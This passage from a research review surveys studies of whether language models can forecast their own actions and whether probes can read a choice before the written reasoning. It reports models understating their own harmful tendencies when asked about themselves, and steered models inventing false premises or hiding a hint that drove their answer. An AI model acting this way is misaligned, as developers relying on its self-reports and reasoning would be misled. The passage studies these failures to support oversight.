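The trained models could also partly predict how often they would give each answer. For example, if a model answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10% when asked for an animal, it should predict a 70% chance that the second character is "a". On a task of this kind, self-prediction training reduced Llama's average error from 23.0 to 8.7, whereas GPT-4o trained on Llama's behaviour had an error of 21.3. The training examples recorded only the most probable answer, not these frequencies. Llama improved less on other properties.

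In the second experiment, Binder and colleagues further trained the GPT-4o model they had taught to predict itself, this time on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This also changed its responses to other prompts, but none of the new training examples described the change. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its forecasts matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. A model that relied only on facts from the earlier training would have kept forecasting the old behaviour.

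Binder and colleagues suspect that the models predict their behaviour by simulating it. A model asked for the second letter of the word it would use to complete the unfinished sentence would internally compute "Fuji" and then extract the "u". This would also explain several failures. The models couldn't predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, which seems to require simulating a long passage, and even the trained GPT-4o didn't beat the baseline on the third word of its response. Self-prediction training also didn't consistently help with broader tests of self-knowledge, including whether copies of a model could coordinate with one another. The coding agent's choice about the directory may come after dozens of commands, so predicting it is more like predicting the main character's name than the second letter of a word.

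### Whether similarity explains the advantage

A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so its guesses about a good response may fit its own behaviour best even if it has no special access to itself. Having each model in a pair predict both itself and the other doesn't remove this advantage, because each is still most similar to itself. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) therefore included near-identical models among the 21 open models they tested. The models had between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, and some differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

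For two sentences S₁ and S₂ that differ in grammar, they measured how strongly a model preferred S₁ by the probability it assigned to each:

log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

They also asked the model which sentence was better English and measured its preference between the two answers. They correlated the judgements of each model A with the sentence probabilities of each model B, including cases where A and B were the same model. If models had privileged access, the correlation in those cases should be higher than the similarity between A and B alone would predict.

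Song and colleagues found no such effect in the 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed enough to be informative. A model's judgements correlated better with the probabilities of models similar to it, but they matched those of a nearly identical model about as well as its own. No correlation exceeded 0.25, even within one model. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, had the same result. Some of its texts were random word sequences, on which the models couldn't agree just by knowing the correct answer.

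These models had no training in self-prediction, and the questions were about English rather than about the model. A model could answer them from what it had read about grammar, without considering which sentence it would be more likely to write. The experiments therefore show that a model's judgements about language are not a direct report of its probabilities, but they are weaker evidence about explicit self-forecasts. They do show the need for a control that *Looking Inward* lacked, which is to compare a model with a near-copy of itself. Song and colleagues accept that larger, closed models might do better.

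Researchers also disagree about whether a model is introspecting when it correctly judges its own sampling temperature. Comşa and Shanahan had a model write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low, and they counted a correct judgement as a modest form of introspection. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) compare this to someone who wakes up, reads a thermometer that an experimenter used while they slept, and correctly reports a fever. Anyone else could have made the same report by reading the thermometer.

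In a repeat of the experiment, four GPT and Gemini models were asked for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences. They nearly always judged their temperature to be high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, they judged their own temperature no better than chance, and no better than other models that saw the same prompt and sentence. The test is demanding because the software applies the temperature after the network has computed its probabilities. The network doesn't receive the setting as an input, so it has to infer it from the words already drawn.

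In the temperature study, Song and colleagues propose that a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Simulating the second character of a response may not meet this standard, because an outsider who can run the model could give it the prompt and read the response using about the same amount of computation. Song and colleagues nevertheless cite the results in *Looking Inward* as evidence of privileged access.

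### Self-prediction without special training

*Me, Myself, and π* looks for privileged access in models that have had no training in self-prediction. Its benchmark has four tasks, and written reasoning is off when the models make their forecasts:

- Predict one of the first ten words of a response.
- Predict which option the model would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it in writing.
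- Work out which of five wordings of a question produced a given response.
- Write clues to a secret word so that a fresh copy of the model can guess it.

Across these tasks, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did on average, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. This counts against the idea that a self-prediction advantage appears only after training. However, the comparison doesn't control for similarity between models, so the advantage could arise because each model resembles itself most. The clue task also reveals less than the word-prediction task, because every model scored above 90% on the clues, while scores on predicting a word ranged from 38% to 60%.

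The dilemma task is closest to forecasting a decision. The researchers ran each model ten times with written reasoning and averaged its probabilities for the two options. They then asked for two answers without reasoning, one a forecast of its eventual choice and the other an immediate choice. To compare them, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

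D(p ‖ q) = Σ p · log(p/q)

Suppose a model chooses option A 80% of the time after reasoning. A forecast of 70% diverges from that rate by about 0.03, while choosing A 40% of the time when answering immediately diverges by about 0.33. GPT-5.2's forecasts were much closer to its choices after reasoning than its immediate choices were.

The forecast therefore did more than report the model's first reaction, but it may not have come from self-knowledge. In Qwen3-32B, asking for a forecast spread the network's attention more evenly over the text of the dilemma. The researchers conjecture that this leads to a broader analysis, as written reasoning would. If so, the model may have predicted its considered choice by analysing the dilemma more thoroughly. To test this, researchers could tell a model to weigh the dilemma carefully and choose at once, using a prompt that doesn't mention its future choice.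 If those answers matched the reasoned ones as closely as the forecasts did, the forecasts would show no extra self-knowledge.

In another experiment, *Me, Myself, and π* trained Qwen3-8B to respond to 500 questions with particular words, chosen at random from a list of 50. The training data contained no questions about the model itself. Afterwards, the model was better at answering questions about what its first or second word would be. Since the words were random, it couldn't have predicted them from general knowledge of how models behave. But the correct answer was the word itself, so the model could succeed by ignoring the request for a forecast and responding to the prompt as it had in training. Binder and colleagues avoid this shortcut by asking for a property of the response.

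### Forecasts of how often a model does something

A developer usually wants to know about a tendency, such as how often the agent acts without permission across many servers. *Strangers to Themselves* tests forecasts of such tendencies on nine evaluations, which cover sycophancy, discrimination, lying under pressure, breaking company policy and other behaviour. It tests six small and medium-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

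In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, the researchers measure how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, separately for each school or university subject. The model forecasts the rate for each subject, and the researchers correlate the forecasts with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 means that the forecasts rise and fall exactly in line with the behaviour. A model that gives the same forecast for every subject scores 0, because it doesn't say where the behaviour is more likely. The averages over all the evaluations and models were:

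| Basis of the forecast | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| A description of the situation, with a question about the model itself | 0.04 |
| The same description, with a question about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| The same record, given to a different model | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions, with a question about the model itself | 0.24 |
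| The exact test questions, with a question about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions, using other models' forecasts about themselves | 0.35 |
| The average measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

More information helped, but asking about the model itself worked about as well as asking the general question. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance.

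A low score would mean little if all models behaved alike, because there would then be nothing specific to a model for it to know. The researchers therefore estimate how much of the variation in a model's behaviour is its own. If r is the correlation between its behaviour and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation that a perfect forecaster could reach given the noise in the measurements, the estimate is

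1 − (r/c)²

For instance, with r at 0.6 and c at 0.8, about 44% of the variation would be specific to the model. The estimated share was about 4% for which subjects a model does poorly on, which varies little between models, and about 97% for following policy as an agent. A model's failure to predict itself better than others can is therefore more informative on the policy evaluations. However, the model was shown only the opening state of those tasks, so it also had to forecast a long interaction.

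A model asked about "capable AI agents in general" might answer by working out what it would do itself, so the similar score for the general question doesn't by itself rule out simulation. *Strangers to Themselves* also found that models' forecasts correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour. If the models had mainly been simulating themselves, their forecasts should have matched their own behaviour clearly better than that of other models.

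The forecasts may contain a little information specific to the model. Combining forecasts based on the exact questions with the other models' average behaviour gave slightly better predictions than that average alone, though this could reflect a good reading of the questions rather than self-knowledge. Frontier models' forecasts from a description were not detectably better than those of smaller models. However, the uncertainty was wide enough that they could be moderately better, and some frontier models misbehaved so rarely on the agent tasks that there was little variation to predict.

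The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves, rather than about AI agents in general, was to lower their forecasts of harmful behaviour. The forecasts were about 15 percentage points lower when models had only a description to go on, and 9 points lower when they had the exact questions. If the coding agent answers "No, I would ask first", the developer should allow for this bias. Asking what a capable AI agent would do with the same instructions and files would probably give a less biased estimate that is about as informative.

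This result also matters for planning. An agent that forecasts its later actions from what AI agents usually do, much as the game-playing model expected to continue like an average player, may avoid a good plan. It may also start a dangerous one because it expects to stop in time, as other agents would.

*Strangers to Themselves* suggests a way to reconcile these results with *Looking Inward*. The network computes the second character of a response when it processes the prompt, so a model can learn to report it. How often the model gives in to objections is a property of its behaviour over many prompts, so no single run of the network contains it. A model might therefore be able to simulate one response but have no comparable way to find its general tendencies.

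### Predicting the effect of changing a prompt

In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested 18 models on nine kinds of question about their own behaviour. In one task, the model sees a prompt and an edited version, and predicts whether the edit would change its answer. In others, it predicts how often its response would have some feature, picks out the part of a prompt that most affects its answer, or writes an edit that would change the answer. In a few tasks, it predicts its own success, which an earlier section covered.

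A model whose answers change after only 5% of edits would score 95% by always forecasting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a simple rule, which uses the model's overall frequencies but ignores the particular question, and call the difference skill. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average skill, at 0.147. The highest possible skill depends on how well the simple rule does. If the rule scores 0.95, even a perfect forecaster has a skill of only 0.05. Zeng and colleagues describe 0.147 as far from the maximum of 1, but this makes the models look worse than they are, because a skill of 1 is possible only when the simple rule scores 0.

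On one arithmetic problem, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the correct answer, 623. When researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini in all ten. Both models had predicted that the addition wouldn't change their answer.

Claude Opus 4.7 made two wrong forecasts of its own behaviour after writing out reasons based on usual practice or the wording of the prompt. In the first case, it gave a 92% chance that its code for a problem would call one of a list of built-in functions, because calling "max" was the most common way to write such code. Only one of its five samples used a function on the list. In the second case, the prompt included an instruction to give a smaller number than its calculation suggested. Opus forecast that removing this instruction would change its answer more than removing either of the other two parts of the prompt,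 but it had ignored the instruction in all five samples. Removing the requirement to answer in hours had a much larger effect, changing the answer from 1 to 60 in most samples.

Zeng and colleagues then trained three open models with reinforcement learning, rewarding accurate self-forecasts. Average skill rose in all three, with some improvement on kinds of question they hadn't practised. But the models did not consistently gain an advantage over other models in predicting their own behaviour. A trained Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, although a comparison between Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B showed an advantage for self-prediction. The advantage seems to depend on which models are compared and how capable they are.

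### From self-modelling to introspection

Zeng and colleagues use "self-modelling" for any agreement between what a model reports about its behaviour and what it does, whatever produces that agreement. A model can therefore be good at self-modelling without introspecting. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone doesn't reveal, and it must come from a representation of those states. They think the self-prediction advantage in *Looking Inward* may meet the first condition but not the second, because a model could gain that advantage by simulating its answer.

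Singh and colleagues apply the first condition to studies in which models learn to predict labels based on their own activations. In one, by Ji-An and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B was given sentences about everyday actions, each labelled according to the activations it produced in the model, and learned to label new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the vectors that represent the words before the network processes them, and it labelled sentences at least as accurately as Llama did. In a separate check, they based the labels on an arbitrary pattern of activations that didn't follow the sentences' meaning, and the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the most common label.

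The second study is closer to forecasting behaviour. Its models had to predict how strong a remembered fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, would be relative to a contradictory claim in the prompt. On one measure, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time, while a classifier that saw only two names from the prompt ("France" and "Rome" in this example) was right 50% of the time. On the other measure, the model scored 54% and the classifier 55%. Because the classifier had no access to the conflict inside the network, the model's success doesn't show that the model had such access.

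Researchers can test a model's access to its internal states more directly by changing its activations and leaving the prompt unchanged. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added vectors representing concepts to the activations of Claude models, and the models sometimes reported that someone had interfered with them. The prompt contained no evidence of the interference. But a model could also give the right answer by detecting that something was unusual, without detecting that someone had changed its activations.

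Singh and colleagues separated these explanations by adding trials in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had roughly reproduced Lindsey's result, but they often reported interference with their activations in these trials too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the version of Claude that Lindsey used, so it might not fail in the same way. They also acknowledge that their results don't show that the models lack introspection.

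Even a model that passed this test might not meet their second condition. A one-line program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some activation exceeded a threshold, and it might always be right without representing those activations as its own states. To settle this, researchers would have to find a mechanism in the network that monitors its other processing. The decision problems in the earlier sections don't depend on the answer, because an agent's estimate of its own action can affect its choice whether the estimate comes from introspection, simulation or general knowledge.

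### When training changes the behaviour to be predicted

Training an agent on its own record could improve its forecasts, but it may also change how the agent behaves. *Strangers to Themselves* reports this problem in four models. After training, the models could forecast the behaviour they had been trained on, but that behaviour had changed when it was measured again, so the forecasts partly described the models as they were before training. The improvement also didn't transfer well. Training on overall rates improved forecasts based on a description but not those based on the exact questions.

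Zeng and colleagues had less trouble with this problem. They took most of their correct answers from the model before training, and updating the answers during training did not significantly change the results. They attribute this to having changed the weights only slightly. The two findings are compatible, because how much behaviour changes probably depends on the training method and on the behaviour.

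If training an agent to forecast its behaviour also changes that behaviour, the developer faces the retraining problem from performative prediction. Suppose an agent deletes a directory 30% of the time. The developer trains it to forecast 30%, and it then deletes the directory 45% of the time. Further retraining may bring the forecast to a fixed point, where it matches the behaviour, but by then the agent may delete the directory far more than 30% of the time. Running the forecast and the act in separate sessions doesn't prevent this, because the forecast affects the act through the agent's weights, not its context.

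## Whether the choice is settled before the written reasoning

A model that predicts its behaviour poorly when asked may still have settled on an action before it writes anything. Suppose the coding agent writes a chain of thought about the shared directory, two paragraphs covering the space it needs and the missing backup, and then asks the developer for permission. Writing those paragraphs may have led it to ask. Or it may have nearly settled on asking by the time it finished reading the request, and then written reasons for that choice. The second possibility is called early commitment, in which the choice is largely fixed before the written reasoning is complete.

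The reasoning and the action could be connected in several ways:

- The agent weighs the options in writing, and the result determines what it does (request → reasoning → action).
- Something the network registers on reading the request, such as the missing backup, shapes the reasoning and the action separately (reasoning ← internal state → action).
- The network represents that it is going to ask, and the reasoning takes this as given (request → forecast → reasoning → action).

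The last case is the only one in which the agent's forecast of its own action influences its deliberation, as it does in the decision theory. But in every case, someone with enough information could predict the action before the reasoning starts. An action can be predictable and still depend on the reasoning, just as a calculator has to compute 17 × 23 even when someone already knows the answer.

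### What probes and steering can show

As a network reads a request, each of its layers produces a vector of activations for every token. To build a probe, researchers take the vector x at the last token before the reasoning, record what the model eventually does in many runs, and fit a simple classifier such as

P(action) = σ(w · x)

where w is a list of learned weights and σ turns any number into a probability. They then test the probe on new requests. The usual score is the AUROC, which is the chance that the probe gives a higher value to a random run with the action than to a random run without it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Unlike plain accuracy, it doesn't reward a probe for always predicting the more common choice.

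A probe's high score shows that the activations contain information about the coming choice, but the network may not use that information. The request alone may also reveal the choice, as the input did in the studies that Singh and colleagues re-examined. A probe's score is therefore weak evidence about the network unless it is higher than the score of a classifier that sees only the words of the request.

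Steering tests whether the direction a probe reads also affects behaviour. Researchers subtract the average activation in runs without the action from the average in runs with it, which gives a vector v. They then add a multiple of v while the model runs:

new x = x + αv

If adding the vector changes the action more often than adding an equally long vector in an unrelated direction, the direction matters to the choice. However, researchers usually keep adding the vector while the model writes its reasoning and its answer. The action could change because the vector altered the reasoning or because it directly affected the answer, so the change doesn't show that the model's state before the reasoning had settled the choice.

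### Choices that a probe can read at the start

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model chooses to call a tool, a choice much like the coding agent's. They used two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two benchmarks that mix requests the available tools can handle with requests they can't. Just before the first word of reasoning, a probe predicted the model's choice with an AUROC above 0.90 for every pairing of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 for three of the four. The AUROC fell when the reasoning was about 5% complete, but was close to 1 by the end. The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time, so the reasoning may have changed some choices.

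The main results don't include a text-only classifier, which might have done well. One benchmark combines a set of requests that the tools fit with a separate set that they don't, so a probe could succeed partly by telling the two sets apart.

Early readability also depends on the task. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They read the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They also took 50 correct answers for each model and task, and checked how often the answer changed when they replaced the reasoning with dots or with a subtly altered version that implied the opposite answer. The ranges cover the five models:

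| Task | AUROC before reasoning | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot an anachronism | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judge whether an action is acceptable | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Judge whether a sports statement is plausible | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Check a logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

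The probe did worst on logical deduction, the task where reasoning helped most. Gemma 2 9B, for example, got 65% of these questions right without reasoning and 90% with it. When the model has to work out the answer in writing, there is less information about that answer for the probe to detect beforehand.

On anachronisms, the probe predicted the answer almost perfectly, and the models kept most of their answers without the reasoning. But misleading reasoning changed more than half of those answers in every model, so the early answer was a strong leaning that the written reasoning could still reverse. Even if the coding agent leans towards asking when it finishes reading the request, it might delete the directory after a paragraph that argues for deletion.

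### Reasoning that supports a steered choice

Esakkiraja and colleagues then steered the tool-calling models towards or away from making a call. With reasoning switched on, the strongest steering changed between 11% and 79% of choices, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction (their abstract gives the range as 7% to 79%). Steering with a vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no choices.

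In one example, a user asks Qwen to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Normally, the model notes this and explains that it can't play music. Under steering, it notes the same limitation but concludes that the user must want the volume function, and sets the volume to 100.

Two language models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared the steered reasoning with the original. On one benchmark, they agreed on the classification of 58 cases in which steering had made Qwen call a tool. In 53 of these, Qwen invented facts, settings or user intentions to support the call, and in the other five it acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds. Invented support was rare when steering stopped a call. Of the 27 cases of this kind on which the two models agreed, 18 mainly showed longer hesitation. The difference may be because an unsuitable call needs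 a false premise to justify it, while a doubt is enough to justify not calling.

These results show that a model can write a justification for a choice that researchers have pushed it towards, but not that it does this without steering, because the vector was also acting on the network as it wrote the justification. Steering changed 26–62% of Qwen's choices with reasoning switched on, but only 18–29% with it off. If the choice were already settled before the reasoning, switching the reasoning off should have made little difference. Some of the effect probably passed through the reasoning, although longer outputs also give the vector more tokens to act on.

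Cox and colleagues found that their steered models sometimes invented a premise to support the new answer, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player". At other times the models reasoned correctly and then contradicted themselves. One wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible. These contradictions suggest that the vector can change an answer without acting through the written reasoning. But the researchers were still applying the vector when the model wrote its answer, so it may have just made the word "No" more likely. Many of the other steered answers had both faults. In a random sample of 200, the judging model found 108 with both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow.

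The same method had little effect on GPT-OSS 20B, a model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. A probe could still predict the model's answers about anachronisms before it reasoned, with an AUROC above 0.9, but steering along the probe's direction changed hardly more answers than steering along a random vector. Cox and colleagues suspect that reasoning models rely more on what they have written.

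### Reasoning that follows a hint

Motivated reasoning defends a conclusion reached for some other reason. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) produced it in three models by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. A hint might be an expert's opinion, an answer already written in the model's name, or a tag marking one option as correct. They counted a response as motivated if the model chose the hinted option but had chosen a different one without the hint, and they kept only cases where the reasoning didn't mention the hint.

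A probe applied before the model wrote any reasoning predicted motivated responses with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82. It is harder to tell from the text whether a response was motivated or the model would have chosen the hinted option anyway. On this test, the early probe did about as well as GPT-5-nano, which read all of the reasoning, and a probe applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano.

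The early probe predicts whether the hint will change the answer, which may be easier than predicting a settled choice. A model that is unsure of the answer is probably easier to sway, so the probe could succeed by detecting uncertainty. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes rely on and whether those features cause the motivated reasoning.

They also tracked how well a probe could recover the hinted option as the reasoning went on. For Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions with an expert's hint, the probe's accuracy was 99% at the start, close to the 25% expected by chance in the middle, and 95% near the end. The model may not need to keep the hint in every activation, since attention can retrieve it from the prompt. Qwen's and Gemma's activations also revealed the hinted option at the end when the model had rejected it, so an option that a probe can recover is not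 necessarily the one the model has chosen.

### An error that reasoning doesn't correct

The question itself can also commit a model to an answer. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to get a car washed. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In 210 runs, the model recommended walking 194 times and driving ten times, and gave no clear answer in the other six. Letting it reason at length first barely helped. One chain of thought covered the weather and the effort of walking, and included a brief mention of where the car was parked, but left that question unresolved.

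The model made the error in every run when Jo told it to structure its answer under fixed headings that included "Action", both with and without prior reasoning. Jo suggests that an early slot for the action commits the model to a choice. This is probably not the whole explanation, because with reasoning switched on, the model fills in the slot only after it has finished reasoning. The instruction may still have shaped that reasoning. When Jo also told the model that the car was in the user's driveway, the error rate with reasoning fell to 85%, the same as with no instructions. Each condition had only 20 runs, so the difference between 85% and 100% is three answers.

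A model that misread the question and then reasoned carefully would also give the same wrong answer every time, so the consistency of the error doesn't show that the choice came first. For more direct evidence, Jo used an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Just before Qwen gave its answer, the oracle predicted "walk" in 15 of 22 runs (68%), compared with 17% on activations from unrelated text. However, it also predicted "walk" in five of the six runs where Qwen then said "drive".

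Jo thinks that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it late. But the oracle may just as well have picked up an association between short distances and walking, which would be there whatever the model was about to recommend. Its answers also depended heavily on how the question was worded. When the activations came from the point where Qwen was already writing "walk", the oracle got 11 of 16 right if asked to choose between walking and driving, but only 2 of 16 if asked what answer the model would give.

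### A decision that stays unreadable until late

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found a case where the decision seems to form during the reasoning. Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to speak or stay silent in a group conversation, for example when someone made a factual error. Before the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 of a classifier that saw only the text. The probe's AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 at one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then rose to 0.976 at the end.

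A weak probe could also produce a flat line, but the same method found an early decision when Mendi and Bent fine-tuned Qwen to give its decision immediately. In that version, a probe on the prompt reached 0.997. They also compared only conversations of the same type, because a probe on a mixed set can score well by detecting where an example came from. The tool-calling study may have this problem.

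The result comes from only 196 short, reconstructed contexts, but full conversations showed a modest early signal beyond what the text revealed. The jump at the end is also ambiguous, because the model has written out its reasons by then and the probe may be detecting those.

Behavioural tests support the view that the reasoning matters. With reasoning, the model spoke at 23% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 99% without it, but it also missed far more good opportunities to speak. Mendi and Bent then cut the reasoning off partway, which changed many decisions. Replacing the reasoning with neutral filler changed even more, so some of the change came from disturbing the usual format. The content of the reasoning had a modest but reliable effect, since keeping the first half moved decisions closer to those the model made with all of it than filler alone did.

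### Reading the next option to be mentioned

Chains of thought often name several options before settling on one, which makes probes within the reasoning hard to interpret. Just before the coding agent writes "I could delete it now", its activations must contain the information needed to produce "delete", even if it is about to reject the idea. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested for this by training two probes on the same activations, one to predict the next option the model would mention and the other its final answer. On the reasoning puzzles, they took these activations just before the model named a wrong option.

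The table gives each probe's accuracy in percentage points above a baseline. For the puzzles, the baseline is chance. For the exam questions, it is the accuracy of always choosing the most common letter.

| Model and task | Next option mentioned | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, artificial puzzles | 73 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, artificial puzzles | 62 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 49 | −1 |
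| Qwen3-8B, exam questions | 23 | 63 |

On the puzzles, the model's activations indicated which option it was about to name, but almost nothing about its final answer until it was about to write that answer. The probe's accuracy was 18%, no better than chance, sixteen tokens before the final answer first appeared in the conclusion, 39% four tokens before, and 86% one token before.

The exam questions gave the opposite result. The probe could predict the final answer before the reasoning had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time, so it was detecting the model's choice rather than the correct answer. Han and colleagues can't say why the results differ, because the tasks, models, probes and positions all differed, and some of the probes failed to train in an attempted matched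 comparison.

This problem is less serious for probes applied before any reasoning, since a model usually starts much the same way whatever it goes on to choose. It is more serious for the near-perfect scores at the end of a chain of thought in the tool-calling and conversation studies, because the model is then about to state its choice.

In an exploratory experiment, Han and colleagues replaced the whole activation vector just before a model mentioned one option with the vector from just before another. The model mentioned the new option next 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases. This is weak evidence about what controls the final answer, because they hadn't set a limit in advance on how large an effect they could rule out. Still, it suggests that an intervention can control what a model is about to write without controlling what it eventually decides.

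### When the preference stops changing

Researchers can also find when a model makes a choice without using a probe, by interrupting its reasoning and making it act at once. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with gpt-oss-20b in a small grid world, where the agent has to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each step the agent reasons and then moves up, down, left or right. The researchers interrupted 1,276 decisions at 98,310 points in total and recorded the probability of each move.

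The model gave the move it eventually made an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning, a little above the 0.25 expected by chance, and 0.92 in the last quarter. Okcu and colleagues define commitment as the earliest point after which the preferred move stays the same. The median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning, and the preference switched an average of six times before commitment. When the text explicitly stated a decision, the preference nearly always settled first, by a median of 523 tokens.

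For a typical move, about half of the reasoning came after the last change of mind. That half may still have mattered, because an agent that double-checks a route and finds no wall will keep its preference, but would have changed it if it had found one. The last switch is also identified by looking back from the end of the trace, so every trace has one, even if the model could easily have switched again. Researchers could test whether the second half can still change the move by inserting a new fact or an error there and seeing whether the model responds.

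Okcu and colleagues also moved the opening of the reasoning from one decision to another. When they forced the model to choose a move, its choice followed the transplanted text, while editing activations gave them only limited control. At least in this setting, the written reasoning helps determine the choice rather than only reporting it.

How early a model settles on an answer may depend on whether it needs written reasoning to do the task. Small models can recognise an anachronism without writing anything, and a probe can read their answers at the start of the reasoning. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B can't decide sensibly when to speak, and a probe can barely read its decision until the reasoning ends. The same model's answers to exam questions were readable much earlier, so the difference isn't only between models. The link to needing the reasoning is still a conjecture, because the studies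 also used different probes. They covered only open models with at most about 20 billion parameters, since outside researchers can't examine the activations of the leading commercial models.

### Why a readable choice is not yet a self-forecast

When a thermostat's sensor reads 17°C, the reading causes the heating to come on, and an observer can use it to predict that this will happen. But the reading represents the room's temperature, and nothing in the thermostat represents what the thermostat will do next.

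An internal state of a language model could work the same way. Cox and colleagues doubt that their probes found anything like the thought "my answer is A". When they translated the probes' directions into words, they tended to get general concepts that bear on the answer, such as "impossible" for anachronisms. They argue that it is reasonable to call such a concept the model's pre-committed answer if an observer can infer the answer from it. That is a sensible use of the term, but the concept is about the sentence the model is judging rather than the model's future reply.

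In the conversation study, a probe applied before the reasoning identified which of five things the group needed, such as a correction or a definition, about half the time. Its accuracy fell as the reasoning went on, and a probe could detect the decision to speak only at the end. The early state contained information about the situation, which an agent can act on without forecasting anything about itself.

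For the coding agent, "this directory has no backup", "deleting it would be wrong" and "I am not going to delete it" would normally occur together, so a probe trained on the agent's behaviour could be detecting any of the three. They can be distinguished when a model acts against its own assessment. In three cases in the grid world, for example, gpt-oss-20b correctly reported that a wall blocked a certain direction and still chose to move that way. In such cases, an accurate forecast would match what the model does, while an assessment would match what it judges best. The probe that tracked Qwen3-8B's wrong exam answers could have been detecting either one, because the model presumably judged those answers to be correct.

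A forecast should also respond to evidence about what will happen. Suppose the developer tells the agent that the server now rejects every delete command. The agent should become nearly certain that it won't delete the directory, although it may still think deleting it would be a good idea. If the state the probe reads doesn't change, that state is probably not a forecast.

### How to test for an anticipated choice

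To show that the reasoning relies on an anticipated choice, researchers would first need to find a state that represents the agent's own upcoming action. They could look for one that tracks "I will delete the directory" both when the agent prefers to delete it and when its instructions require it to. The state should respond differently when the agent only thinks deletion is wise, or when it expects another agent to delete the directory. The state should also predict what the agent says when asked to forecast its action.

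The researchers would then alter that state only at the last token before the reasoning. Any change in the reasoning would have to come from the altered state, not from continued steering as each new token is written. The steering experiments described above didn't isolate the starting state. The researchers would also ask the agent separately how good each option is, to check that they had changed its forecast without changing its assessment of the options.

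If the reasoning relies on the forecast, an agent made to expect deletion should start to treat deletion as settled. It might plan how to warn the directory's other users, or look for reasons to delete it, even though it doesn't rate deletion any higher than before. The researchers could also give the altered reasoning to a copy of the agent with unaltered activations. If the copy also deletes the directory, the forecast can affect the action through the written reasoning. If only the original agent deletes it, the altered activations probably affected the choice directly.

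## How a stated forecast changes what a model does next

A coding agent's written forecast is much easier to alter than one in its activations, because a developer can edit the text and run the agent again. Psychologists can't edit people's predictions about themselves, but they have long compared people who were asked to predict their own behaviour with people who weren't.

### People who predict their own behaviour

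*Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote* (Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues, 1987) describes an experiment in which S. J. Sherman asked people whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society, and 49% said they would. When they were later asked to do it, 31% agreed, compared with 4% of people who had made no prediction. The 49% forecast was 18 percentage points too high for the people who made it, but 45 points too high for those who had made no prediction. Sherman called such errors self-erasing, and psychologists call the change in behaviour the self-prophecy effect.

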